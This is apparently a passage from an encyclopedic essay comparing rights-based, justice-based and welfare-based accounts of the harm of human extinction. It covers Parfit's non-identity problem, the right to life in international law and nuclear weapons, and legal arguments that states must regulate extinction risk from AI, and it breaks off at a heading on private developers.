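# Human extinction and future generations in human rights law, theories of justice and welfare accounting

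## What is lost in human extinction, and three ways of counting harm

Human extinction means that no human being is alive and none will be again. A war, an engineered disease or a fall in births that never reversed could in principle cause it. For most of Western history, educated people thought it impossible because they believed that a perfect creation could not lose any of its kinds, or that God had other plans for humanity. That belief weakened after the French naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species by 1800, and nuclear weapons later made human extinction a practical worry. Natural hazards are an unlikely cause, since humans have survived them for at least 200,000 years. Humans have no such long record of surviving nuclear weapons, engineered organisms or advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and estimates of the danger rest largely on expert judgement.

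Nearly everyone agrees that a catastrophe that killed all of humanity would be terrible, but people disagree about why. Human rights law works with claims that people hold, mostly against states. Theories of justice between generations deal with what one generation may take and what it must leave behind. Longtermism holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people may live in it, and its defenders usually measure gains and losses in well-being. Lawyers and philosophers who start from these different approaches can find different losses in the same extinction. The difference now matters in practice for AI, where extinction is at the top of some published lists of risks and barely appears in others.

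### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential risk

Global catastrophe has no agreed definition, but writers generally use the term for an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world, perhaps enough to threaten civilisation. A nuclear war and famine that killed five billion people would be a global catastrophe but not extinction, because more than three billion people would remain and could have children.

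The term "existential risk" comes from a 2002 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, quotes his definition, under which the bad outcome must either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition covers more than extinction. It includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, even if millions of people were still alive, and a worldwide tyranny that never ended. It may also exclude some cases of human extinction, because intelligent machines that people had built might count as Earth-originating intelligent life. If humans disappeared but left such machines behind, that might not be an existential catastrophe.

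The chapter criticizes Bostrom for setting the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that planetary-scale suffering falls into a lesser class whenever humanity survives it. The definition seems harmless as a label for one kind of risk. The criticism has more force when people use the label to rank harms, because they then treat permanence as more important than the number of people who suffer, a moral claim on which philosophers disagree.

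The word "human" is also ambiguous. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on the term's senses, points out that whether and how people ought to prevent extinction often depends on what they take humanity to mean, which in turn depends on what they value about humans. Someone who values reason might accept a thinking machine as a successor, while someone who values the species would not. In what follows, "human" means a member of *Homo sapiens*, so a world of machines without any humans counts as human extinction.

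### The two losses

Extinction by catastrophe would kill everyone alive at the time. About 8.3 billion people are alive now, according to the United Nations estimate in the German news agency dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July 2026. All of these people will die anyway, so a catastrophe would take the years they had left and add the suffering of dying and of watching others die. From here on, this loss is called the deaths of the living.

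The other loss is that of later lives, the people who would have been born but never are. Current births give a rough idea of the size of this loss. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, count 132 million births and 63 million deaths in 2025. In the United Nations projections they use, births stay near 135 million a year for two decades and then decline slowly. At the 2025 rate, about 13 billion people would be born in a hundred years.

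Ten billion births a century is therefore a rounded-down figure. There is some reason to round down, because world fertility may already have dropped below replacement level, the rate at which each generation just replaces itself. The Russian site APN gives 2026 as the probable year in *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, its account of research by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University. If the trend holds, the researchers expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Ten billion births is a fair guess for the next hundred years but a much less certain one for later centuries, since births would keep falling for as long as fertility stayed below replacement.

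If ten billion people would otherwise be born each century, then after about 83 years the lives that never began would outnumber the deaths. How many more centuries to count is a question for the longtermist calculation.

People usually imagine mass death and the loss of future generations together, but the first can happen without the second. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion people and leave 83 million alive. The second would also kill those 83 million, adding only about one percent to the number of deaths, but it would end all later births. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars, but Parfit thought the difference between the wars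 was far greater.

In the opposite case, nobody is killed. Suppose every couple on Earth freely decided to have no children. Everyone alive would live out a normal life, and humans would be extinct about a century later. The only lives missing would be those of people who would otherwise have been born.

### Three conceptions of harm, and a factory

A smaller, simpler case than extinction shows how the three ways of counting harm differ. A factory pours solvent into the river of a town of 5,000 people, and ten residents die of it. The owner closes the factory, but the soil and river stay toxic, and for a century the town is poorer than it would have been. Who did the pollution harm, and compared with what? Who had a duty to prevent it? May we add up the harms to different people?

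On the **rights conception**, harm is the violation of a claim that a person holds against someone with a duty. The ten dead are the clearest victims, because each had a claim to life. Harm is measured against the treatment they were owed, so it makes no difference if the factory had paid one of them good wages for twenty years before the solvent killed him. The duty falls on identifiable parties, here the owner and the state that failed to regulate the owner. Lawyers call the state's duty a positive obligation because it requires action to protect a right, beyond not violating it. Adding harms together plays a small role. Ten deaths are worse than one because they are ten violations, but no number of small wage losses amounts to a death. The town's long poverty counts only where it pushes someone below a standard they can claim, such as safe drinking water, so a century of somewhat lower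 incomes might violate nobody's rights.

That century matters a great deal on the **justice conception**, where harm is an unfair distribution of benefits, burdens or risks, in this case between generations. The people who lived in the town while the factory ran took the wages and profits, and left their successors contaminated soil. The harm is judged against the share that a fair arrangement would have left those successors, and theories of justice disagree about how large that share is. The duty belongs to a whole generation, which has to act through its institutions, so it is harder to find a defendant. One compares shares instead of summing them, so a big gain to the factory's own generation does not make up for an unfair loss to its grandchildren, even if the total is positive. The ten deaths also count, as a burden that fell on some people while others collected the profit.

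The **welfare conception** defines harm as a reduction in the total well-being of all affected, weighted by probability, and here the adding up is the whole method. Some invented figures make it concrete. Say each of the ten lost 40 years of life, which is 400 years. Say also that the contamination leaves every one of the 5,000 residents with one percent less well-being than they would otherwise have had, in each year of the century:

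5,000 people × 0.01 × 100 years = 5,000 years' worth of well-being

On these figures the lasting poverty is more than twelve times as bad as the deaths. Losses are measured against what would have happened if the factory had run cleanly. If the chance of the solvent escaping had been only one in ten, the expected loss from storing it by the river would be a tenth of the total, or 540 years. The duty falls on anyone who could have improved the outcome, and on the owner only because the owner was well placed to do so.

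A human rights lawyer would object to the calculation itself, whatever numbers went into it. An economist might reply that public authorities make such trade-offs every time they set a pollution limit, whether or not they write down the numbers. Both have a point, and real positions are usually more mixed. Courts weigh competing interests against each other, some rights theorists accept that the number of people matters when a rescuer can save only one of two groups, and some welfare theorists give extra weight to the worst off.

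### Worse for whom?

By the factory's hundredth year, almost everybody in the town had been born after the pollution began. Without the factory, their parents might have worked elsewhere and met other partners, and these townspeople might never have existed. It is therefore hard to say that the pollution made them worse off. This is the non-identity problem, which the next section discusses. The conclusion one draws from it depends on which of two views one accepts.

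On a **person-affecting view**, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some particular person. On an **impersonal view**, an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody. If a town is poorer in year 100 than it would have been if events had gone differently and other people lived there, someone with an impersonal view can call that a loss, but someone with a person-affecting view must first find a person who lost something.

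People who share the welfare conception can still disagree about whose well-being to count. Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century and Jan Narveson in the twentieth were both utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being that results. Sidgwick saw nothing wrong in one person's celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. Narveson thought that if everyone freely chose childlessness, nothing bad would have happened, since nobody would be worse off, and that people have no duty to keep the species going.

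Person-affecting views differ in what they imply about extinction. Strict versions give no weight to "extra" people, those whose existence depends on the choice. Moderate versions give them some weight, though less than people who will exist anyway, and even a small weight can add up to a large loss over enough centuries of births. Other theorists hold an asymmetry, on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. In its strongest form, the asymmetry makes extinction seem like an improvement, because the future would contain some miserable lives and no number of happy ones could offset them. Most people find that conclusion very hard to accept, which is a reason to doubt the strongest form.

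An impersonal loss need not be a loss of well-being. Some philosophers regret that extinction would leave science and other projects that span generations unfinished. Others fear losing what may be the only beings in the universe able to act on ideas of right and wrong.

Followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus hold that death harms nobody, since no one is left to suffer it. On that view, an instant and painless end for everyone would not harm even the people it killed. The usual answer is that death harms people by depriving them of the years they would have had. The victim is then someone who lived and lost something, which is not true of people who never come to exist.

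### Extinction under each conception

The rights conception counts extinction by catastrophe as some 8.3 billion violations of the right to life. It is harder to apply to people who would have lived later. If the factory's solvent reaches a child who drinks from the river in 2080, that child exists and can hold a claim, even though the polluter acted decades earlier. If humans die out before then, there is no child and, it seems, no claim. The rights conception therefore treats long-lasting pollution and extinction quite differently, although both are harms to "the future" in ordinary speech. Some philosophers deny that a claim needs an existing holder, and argue that possible people could have a claim to come into existence. Most theories of rights do not recognize such a claim.

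Theories of justice between generations face a similar problem. A share can be unfair only if someone receives it, and extinction leaves no later generation that gets too little. The deaths are not a clear case of unfair distribution either, because a catastrophe that kills everyone spreads its burden rather evenly. Questions of fairness remain about who benefited from a dangerous technology and who bore its risk without a say. The young would also lose more years than the old.

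Under the welfare conception, which losses count depends on whether one takes an impersonal or a person-affecting view. The table shows which losses, at first sight, count under each conception.

| Conception | Deaths of the living | Loss of later lives |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Yes, as a violation for each person | Apparently not: nobody ever holds the claim |
| Justice | In part, through who gained from the risk and who bore it | Unclear: no later generation receives an unfair share |
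| Welfare, impersonal view | Yes, as lost years and suffering | Yes, and it may be the larger loss |
| Welfare, strict person-affecting view | Yes, as lost years and suffering | No |

Eight cases will test these entries, and the first is another of Parfit's, about a generation that uses up its resources.

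## Parfit's depletion case and the non-identity problem

In Parfit's depletion case, a community must choose whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for two centuries than they would have under conservation, then much worse for many centuries because they will have to find substitutes for what their ancestors consumed. Most people feel that the community ought to conserve, and the obvious reason is that depletion would harm its descendants. Parfit (1984) argued in *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of his book *Reasons and Persons*, that this reason is mistaken because depletion would be worse for nobody who ever lives, even though it would lower the quality of life for centuries.

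### How a policy changes who is born

Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm cell. If your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, the egg would have been different, and even a delay of a few seconds would almost certainly have meant a different sperm cell. Parfit claimed only that a person would in fact never have existed if their parents had not conceived them within a month of the actual date. He left aside whether this is a necessary truth, so people with rival theories of personal identity can all accept it. The claim implies that if a woman's parents had married other people, she would never have existed.

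Public policies change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. The European Commission has found that Erasmus, the European student exchange programme, may have led to the birth of more than a million babies, according to Lukas Meyer's *Intergenerational Justice* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Very few of them would exist if their parents had stayed at home. A policy on energy or natural resources has the same sort of effect on a whole population, and the effect grows because each person born in place of someone else has different children. Parfit thought it plausible that after one or two centuries, nobody living in the community would have been born under the other policy. He asked how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

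The numbers in this version of the case are invented. Ten million people are born in the community in every century after the choice, under either policy. Each life has a quality score, where 100 is excellent and anything above 0 is worth living. After the sixth century, the choice of policy no longer makes a difference.

| Period after the choice | Score under Conservation | Score under Depletion | Share of people under Depletion who would also have lived under Conservation |
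|---|---|---|---|
| Century 1 | 60 | 65 | Half |
| Century 2 | 60 | 65 | One in twenty |
| Centuries 3 to 6 | 60 | 30 | None |

Marta, a hypothetical person born in year 350 of Depletion, has a score of 30. The philosopher David Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, pictures people like her, who walk to work and read by candlelight because earlier generations wasted so much. Under Conservation, people in her century would have scored 60, but Marta cannot say that she would have, because her great-grandparents would never have met and she would not exist.

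Marta's life is not worse for her than never existing on either of two views that Parfit found defensible. On one view, causing someone to exist cannot benefit that person, but a life worth living is still not worse than no life. On the other, causing someone to exist can be a benefit, so Depletion benefited Marta. Everyone else born in centuries three to six is likewise no worse off, and the people born earlier either gained 5 points or also owe their existence to the policy.

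The argument requires lives that are worth living. If Marta's score were below 0, she would have an ordinary complaint. It also requires that the two populations have no members in common. Jörg Tremmel has argued that climate policy has an insignificant effect on people's identities, but *Climate change, intergenerational justice, and the non-identity effect* rejects his argument and concludes that the size of the effect depends on which two policies one compares. That seems right, since two slightly different fuel taxes might leave many people in common for a long time, whereas abandoning fossil fuels and burning them all probably would not. The puzzle arises as long as some choices are as large as that.

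### What the puzzle does to the three conceptions of harm

On the welfare conception, everything depends on the choice between an impersonal and a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view Depletion is a large loss. Twenty million people score 5 points more than the people who would have lived under Conservation, and forty million score 30 points less:

(20 million × 5) − (40 million × 30) = −1,100 million points

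On a strict person-affecting view, only people who would exist under both policies count. They include 5.5 million people born after the choice, all in the first two centuries. Each of these gains 5 points from depletion, and nobody who counts loses. On this view, depletion is therefore a small improvement, and it would still be one if the later score were 1 instead of 30.

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, split the strict view into two principles. One holds that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one, and the other that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. He thought both were deeply mistaken, but a person can hold one without the other. David Boonin, whose book on the problem Parfit discusses, accepts that policies like Depletion make things go worse but denies that choosing them is wrong. Boonin concedes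 that this denial is hard to believe in a harsher case, where a cheap energy policy lets toxic waste leak after five hundred years and kills tens of thousands of people. Those people, too, would never have existed if the community had chosen the safe policy.

The non-identity problem also creates a difficulty for the justice conception, even though that conception compares the shares of different generations and does not need the same person on both sides. Marta's generation scores 30, and the generations that used up the resources scored 65. This was supposed to be unfair because Marta's generation got less than a fair arrangement would have left them, but no arrangement would have left those particular people more than they got. One can still say that whoever lives in the fourth century ought to get a fair share. But the complaint then attaches to a place in history that different people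 might have filled, so it is unclear whom the community treated unfairly.

The difficulty for the rights conception is what counts as violating a claim. A right to welfare protects a person's interests, and many philosophers think one violates it only by setting those interests back. If that means leaving the person worse off than they would otherwise have been, the community did not violate Marta's right. Anyone who thinks it did must identify a harm that does not depend on this comparison, or a violation that involves no harm.

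### The replies

Parfit's own first reply was that an outcome can be worse even if it has no victim. In a case from his 2017 article, Clare can conceive a child now who will have a disease and die at forty, or wait two months and conceive a child who will live to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait. If she does not, her child cannot complain, since waiting would have produced somebody else. Parfit proposed principle Q, which says that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived. Under Q, it is worse if Clare does not wait. Depletion is also worse than Conservation, since sixty million people are born under each, and they average about 42 points under Depletion instead of 60.

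Under Q, Marta must accept the uncomfortable conclusion that it would have been better if someone else had lived in her place. Parfit thought a person could accept this about their own life. It means only that another person would probably have had a better life, not that Marta's existence is bad or that she has to regret it. Q is also of little practical use to a court, because it ranks outcomes and leaves open who owed what to whom.

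Parfit later decided that it had been a mistake to put the point impersonally, because many people believe that this part of morality must be about benefits to persons. In an unfinished article that he submitted the day before he died, he proposed counting being brought into existence as a benefit. On this view, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. Clare ought to wait because existing would benefit the child who lives to eighty more than it would benefit the child who dies at forty.

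Meyer changes the notion of harm so that Depletion can still have victims. On the ordinary notion, an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they were before or would otherwise have been. On the threshold notion, an act harms someone if it leaves them below a minimum standard, whatever the alternative was, and this includes bringing them into existence below it. If the standard is 40 points, Depletion harms forty million people, Marta among them. If it is 25, Depletion harms nobody, and the community may halve its descendants' quality of life. Meyer thinks basic needs are a plausible measure, such as the food a person needs to avoid illness or death. That is easier to defend than an arbitrary score, but it protects people only from destitution, not from lesser hardships such as living by candlelight.

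The threshold notion also gives odd results for people who are well off. If a thief takes a new convertible from a rich man's garage, the man stays far above any minimum, so on the threshold notion alone the thief has not harmed him. Meyer therefore combines the two notions, so that an act can harm someone in either way. One of Parfit's examples shows a drawback of this combination. A health service can afford only one of two programmes. It can treat unborn children who have a certain condition, or it can advise women who carry the condition to wait two months before conceiving, after which it disappears. Parfit held that the programmes are equally worthwhile. On the combined notion, cancelling the treatment is probably worse, because it leaves particular children both below the threshold and worse off than they would have been.

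Parfit gave a general argument against explaining these cases by what someone does to the child. Suppose that Sarah, unlike Clare, can only have children who will die at forty. Their lives would be well worth living, and most people think that she may have one. Clare, if she does not wait, treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. If Sarah does not wrong her child, then neither does Clare, and anything wrong with Clare's choice must concern the other child she could have had. A defender of the threshold can answer that forty good years are above the minimum, so neither mother harms her child. This answer does not explain what is wrong with Clare's choice, but the threshold can still explain Marta's case if 30 points is below the minimum.

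James Woodward replies that an act can violate someone's rights even if it doesn't harm them. In his example, an airline clerk refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the clerk still violated his right not to suffer racial discrimination. The same reasoning fits a case by Gregory Kavka, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. A couple signs a contract to conceive a child and, for $50,000, hand it over at birth to a wealthy man as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not have existed without the contract, but the couple violated its right not to be a slave. For this reply to cover her case, Marta would need a right of that sort, perhaps a right to enough water. Some philosophers object that she cannot have had any rights when the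 community made its choice. Meyer answers that she has rights once she is alive, and that earlier acts can violate them then.

Parfit doubted that a violation matters much if its victim does not regret it. When a surgeon performs needed heart surgery on an unconscious patient, nobody thinks the surgeon did wrong, because one can assume the patient's consent. Marta is glad to be alive, so perhaps one can assume her consent too. But the surgeon acted for the patient's sake, while the community used up the resources for its own comfort. Meyer also points out that a person can have a legitimate complaint about an act without wishing it had never happened.

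A harder objection to Woodward's reply is that it condemns too much. If the child's right makes the contract couple's act wrong, it seems also to make it wrong for an enslaved couple with no means of escape to have a child, who would be a slave too. That is hard to accept. One possible answer is that only the contract couple exploit their child. But exploitation is a matter of unfair gain, so this explanation moves from the rights conception towards the justice conception. It also fits Depletion only because the early generations gained, since a community that wrecked its resources through carelessness and gained nothing would not have exploited anyone.

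Some lawyers and philosophers reply that the right belongs to a class of people whose members are not yet fixed. On this view, Marta could not have been better off, but "the people living in year 350" could have been, since they score 30 under Depletion and would have scored 60 under Conservation. Parfit considered the same move for a mother and "her child", and compared it to praising a general for always making his the winning side. The general might do this by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. The phrase is true in both cases, but he shows military skill only in the first. Similarly, "the people living in year 350" are worse off under Depletion only because the phrase refers to different people under each policy.

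In a better version of this reply, the holder is a group that lasts while its members change. Avner de-Shalit describes communities that extend across generations in this way. A town that loses its fishery is the same town before and after, even if nobody who lived there at the start is still alive. This seems to work for things that people hold together, such as a language or a territory. It is less convincing for Marta's poverty, because it is hard to see how a town could be poor except through the poverty of its residents.

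M. A. Roberts, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the problem, questions an earlier step. Before the community chose, Marta's chance of existing was minute under both policies, say one in a trillion. If we multiply that chance by how well she would live, her expected welfare was 30 trillionths of a point under Depletion and 60 trillionths under Conservation. Conservation was therefore the better prospect for her, so a person-affecting view can count Depletion as a wrong. One can object that Marta's complaint is about the life she has, and that no likely course of events would have given her a better one.

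### Same people, same number, different numbers

Parfit sorted choices by asking whether the same people would live whichever option we took and, if not, whether the same number would. Clare's choice affects who will live but not how many, so he called it a Same Number Choice. In the 2017 article's example of a Same People Choice, Ruth is already pregnant and can take a painless treatment that will let her child live to eighty instead of forty. If she refuses, she harms her child in the ordinary sense. Sarah's decision whether to have a child at all is a Different Number Choice, and neither ordinary harm nor Q applies to it. Strictly speaking, most public policies are Different Number Choices too, because they change how many children people have. Parfit thought we can ignore this when we cannot predict whether the number will rise or fall.

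Extinction by catastrophe is partly like Ruth's case, because the people it kills would have existed anyway and lose the years they had left. The non-identity problem therefore does not apply to their deaths. The loss of later lives is like Sarah's case, but on a vast scale, and in one of the two outcomes no later people exist.

Parfit invented a case that isolates this loss. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but the method makes them unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, and human history ends when they have all died. On the strict principles, this outcome is not bad and nobody has acted wrongly. Parfit thought the outcome would probably be very much worse than a future with people in it, given what those people could achieve in the next million or billion years.

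### The replies when nobody comes after

On the threshold notion of harm, extinction harms no later person, because nobody exists below the standard. Meyer accepts this, and allows that a view of justice built on such a standard may give us no reason to prefer a future in which everyone lives far above it to one with no people. This result comes from the asymmetry between creating miserable lives and creating happy ones, with the threshold separating the two.

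The threshold notion gives an odder result for Parfit's two wars, one of which kills 99 percent of humanity and the other everyone. Suppose that the survivors' descendants lived in ruins, below the standard, for five centuries. On this notion, the first war would harm all of them as well as the people it killed, while the second would kill 83 million more people but harm no descendants. With enough generations of misery, the war that left survivors would count as the greater harm. This does not refute Meyer's notion, because he does not present it as a complete theory of what we owe the future, but it does mean that the notion cannot be the reason for fearing extinction more than a ruined world.

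Woodward's reply has the same limit. Smith and the child whom the couple sold both existed, and even a right that can be violated without making its holder worse off needs a holder. Marta might complain that her ancestors left her too little water, but in the thousand-year case nobody exists after the last generation to hold such a right. One could add a right to come into existence, but Meyer finds it implausible that anyone has one, and every couple who stopped at two children would have violated it.

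The two versions of the class reply give different results for extinction. The first uses a description, "the people living in year 350", which picks out some people under Conservation and others under Depletion, so their scores can be compared. After extinction the description picks out nobody, so there is no score to compare with 60. The second version concerns a lasting group, humanity, which exists now and would cease to exist. If humanity has an interest in continuing, extinction sets back that interest, and no unborn person has to hold the claim. Only this version accounts for the loss of later lives, but it also needs more defence. In the thousand-year case, every living member of humanity wants the long life and accepts the consequence, and it is not obvious that a group can have an interest that all its members freely give up.

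Roberts's argument about chances does not apply to extinction either, although it seems stronger there because extinction reduces Marta's chance of existing from one in a trillion to zero. On Roberts's version of the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists in it, and Marta does not exist in a world without people. Boonin's position is unaffected, since he could grant that the empty future is worse and still deny that choosing it is wrong.

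Q does not apply when the outcomes contain different numbers of people. Parfit knew that it would have to follow from some wider theory, but several theories that imply Q have different implications for extinction. If the Depletion community has no more children after the second century, it has twenty million people at 65 points each. If it carries on, it has another forty million at 30. Maximising total well-being favours carrying on, by 2,500 million points to 1,300 million. Maximising the average favours dying out, by 65 points to about 42. Critical-level theories count a life as an improvement only if it scores above some level, and with that level at 40 they also favour dying out. If the later lives scored 60, critical-level theories would favour carrying on, but dying out would still give the higher average.

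These theories all agree about Clare and Depletion, so those cases give no reason to prefer one theory over another. The total theory makes the loss of later lives count most reliably, but it implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a very large population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. His later proposal, on which existing can be a benefit, also gives a reason against extinction, since more people would benefit if humanity survived. But its two parts may conflict in the thousand-year case, because each of the last people might benefit more from a thousand years of life than any later person would from eighty.

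The remaining possibility is that the victims are people who do exist, or did. Meyer's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an obligation not to wilfully destroy the goods that earlier generations handed down, or the conditions that living people need for projects that reach into the future. We owe this to our predecessors and contemporaries, and later people merely benefit from it, so it holds even when there will be no later people. Catriona McKinnon argues that living people are victims in another way, because creating or speeding up something that could cause extinction undermines human security even if the extinction never happens. Neither argument gives the unborn a claim. In the thousand-year case, McKinnon's argument provides little reason to object because nobody feels threatened, so the objection would have to rest mostly on the obligation to predecessors,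 against the wishes of everyone alive.

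## The right to life, from nuclear weapons to advanced AI

Legal arguments about the right to life have to begin with a text, and the one with the widest reach is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. Under Article 6, every human being has an inherent right to life, the law must protect this right, and nobody may arbitrarily take a life. The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts that monitors the treaty, sometimes publishes its interpretation of an article as a "general comment". Its current interpretation of Article 6 is *General comment No. 36* (2019), adopted in 2018. A general comment does not bind states as the treaty does, but anyone who wants to bring a case about the right to life would probably start with this one.

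### Who holds the right and what states must do

The right to life belongs to individual human beings. The UN Human Rights Committee's general comment on the right describes it as one that "inheres in every human being", whatever their race, sex, disability or age, and even if they have committed the most serious crimes. The comment does not extend the right to a fetus. Its paragraph on abortion concerns the rights of pregnant women and girls, and requires states to provide safe and legal abortion where a pregnancy endangers their life or health. Some treaties protect life earlier. The American Convention on Human Rights does so "in general, from the moment of conception". Even this protection does not cover the people who would have lived in 2300, because they have not been conceived.

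The right protects people against acts and omissions that are intended or can be expected to cause their unnatural or premature death. A state can violate Article 6 by failing to act against a reasonably foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. The Committee set no minimum probability for such threats, and its examples include murders by criminal gangs, industrial accidents, pollution, hunger and disease. It also wants states to prepare for disasters such as tsunamis, radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services.

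The duty to act against these threats is a positive obligation, and the standard is due diligence, roughly the effort expected of a responsible government. States must take reasonable measures, but not ones that burden them disproportionately. In the case of the solvent factory, international human rights law would not bind the owner directly. The state would have to regulate and inspect the plant, investigate the ten deaths and make sure the families received compensation. The UN Human Rights Committee asks for "continuous supervision" of private hospitals, transport companies and similar businesses. It also extends the duty to companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on lives abroad. If the river carried the solvent across a border, the state would therefore have duties to the people downstream.

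### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the main example of how lawyers apply the right to life to deaths on the largest scale. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee declared that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is incompatible with respect for this right, because they kill indiscriminately and can destroy human life "on a catastrophic scale". It added that either may be an international crime. The Committee also said that states must prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction, refrain from developing or testing them, destroy existing stocks and guard against accidental use. It qualified all these duties with "in accordance with their international obligations", so a nuclear-armed state can argue that it must disarm only as far as its other treaties require.

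Sanders-Zakre's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD* reports that several nuclear-armed states objected more broadly while the Committee was considering the text, but does not name them. They argued that weapons of mass destruction were outside the Covenant's scope altogether. The Covenant then had 172 parties, including every nuclear-armed state except China, which had signed but not ratified it. In 1984 the Committee had already called nuclear weapons one of the greatest threats to the right to life and written that their use should be considered a crime against humanity. The 2018 text is firmer about the right to life but more cautious about whether using these weapons is a crime.

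Between those two comments, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered in July 1996 with an advisory opinion, which does not bind states. Some governments had argued that any use would violate Article 6. The Court agreed that the Covenant continues to apply in wartime, but held that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in war are arbitrary. This greatly weakened the governments' argument, since Article 6 could not forbid a nuclear strike that the law of armed conflict allowed.

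The Court then concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to that law, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, carried the conclusion with his casting vote. The Court acknowledged that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation and harm future generations, yet the possible exception depends on the survival of one state. Bedjaoui wrote in a separate declaration that it would be foolhardy to put a state's survival above mankind's, but the Court did not make that a rule.

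Judge Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka dissented because he thought that using nuclear weapons was unlawful in all circumstances. He argued that the rights of future generations had already become part of international law, through treaties, the writings of jurists and general legal principles. He also argued that no generation was entitled to inflict the damage caused by nuclear weapons on its successors. Much of the damage that concerned him, such as lasting radioactive contamination and genetic injury, affects people born after a war. Those people would exist only if the war left survivors, so his argument about their rights works better for such a war than for one that kills everyone.

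Another of Weeramantry's arguments does fit extinction. He cited the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's remark that law concerns arrangements for continued existence, not those of a suicide club, and concluded that no legal system could give one of its members a right to annihilate the community it serves. This argument rests on the purpose of having law, so it does not require an unborn claimant. For the same reason, it concerns what states may do and adds little to anyone's right to life.

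### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that the right to life applies to extinction by AI. They note that experts disagree about how likely such an extinction is but generally agree that the probability is above zero. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers believed that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They find no law that deals with this danger directly, not even the European Union's AI Act or the Council of Europe's AI convention, but argue that more general rules of international law already require states to regulate.

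The argument begins with the precautionary principle. Under its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible. Druzin and colleagues extend this to dangers whose existence scientists dispute, including extinction by AI. To support this, they note that governments and courts have applied precaution to chemicals, biotechnology, food and public health, and that the Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of its concerns. If precaution has always been meant to protect people, it would be odd to exclude AI that might kill everyone.

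This is a good argument about what the law should become, but it overstates existing law, and the article's footnotes cite the opposing authorities. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) wrote that, at least outside environmental law, the precautionary principle still awaited authoritative formulation. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle applied only to the environment. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has been more favourable. In 2011 it saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, and in 2024 it held that states must apply precaution to greenhouse gas emissions that pollute the sea. Neither opinion is about a technology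 like AI.

Lawyers also disagree about what precaution requires. James Crawford, an authority on international law, described it as a justification for regulating before the evidence is clear, which would help a state facing a complaint under trade law. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, thought it could also oblige a state to act. A more demanding version shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to carry out a dangerous activity, who must show that it is safe. Weeramantry defended this shift in an earlier dissent, in 1995, when New Zealand tried to revive its case against French nuclear tests, arguing that the party causing the danger may hold most of the information about it.

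Druzin and colleagues want to shift the burden of proof to AI developers and keep their products off the market until the developers fully understand the potential effects, including extinction. They concede that this version of the precautionary principle does not yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. In practice, the rule might amount to a ban, because nobody fully understands the effects of a general-purpose technology before people use it.

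The legal scholar John McGinnis opposes early regulation of AI. He holds that the benefits of AI are certain and the danger of extinction speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration mentions cost-effective measures, which means finding the cheapest way to reduce a danger, whereas a cost-benefit analysis could conclude that reducing it is not worth the cost. They also cite Cass Sunstein, an influential critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. They represent Sunstein fairly, but regulators would still have to judge whether a danger is plausible, because otherwise his principle would apply to any catastrophe that someone could imagine.

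### Private developers

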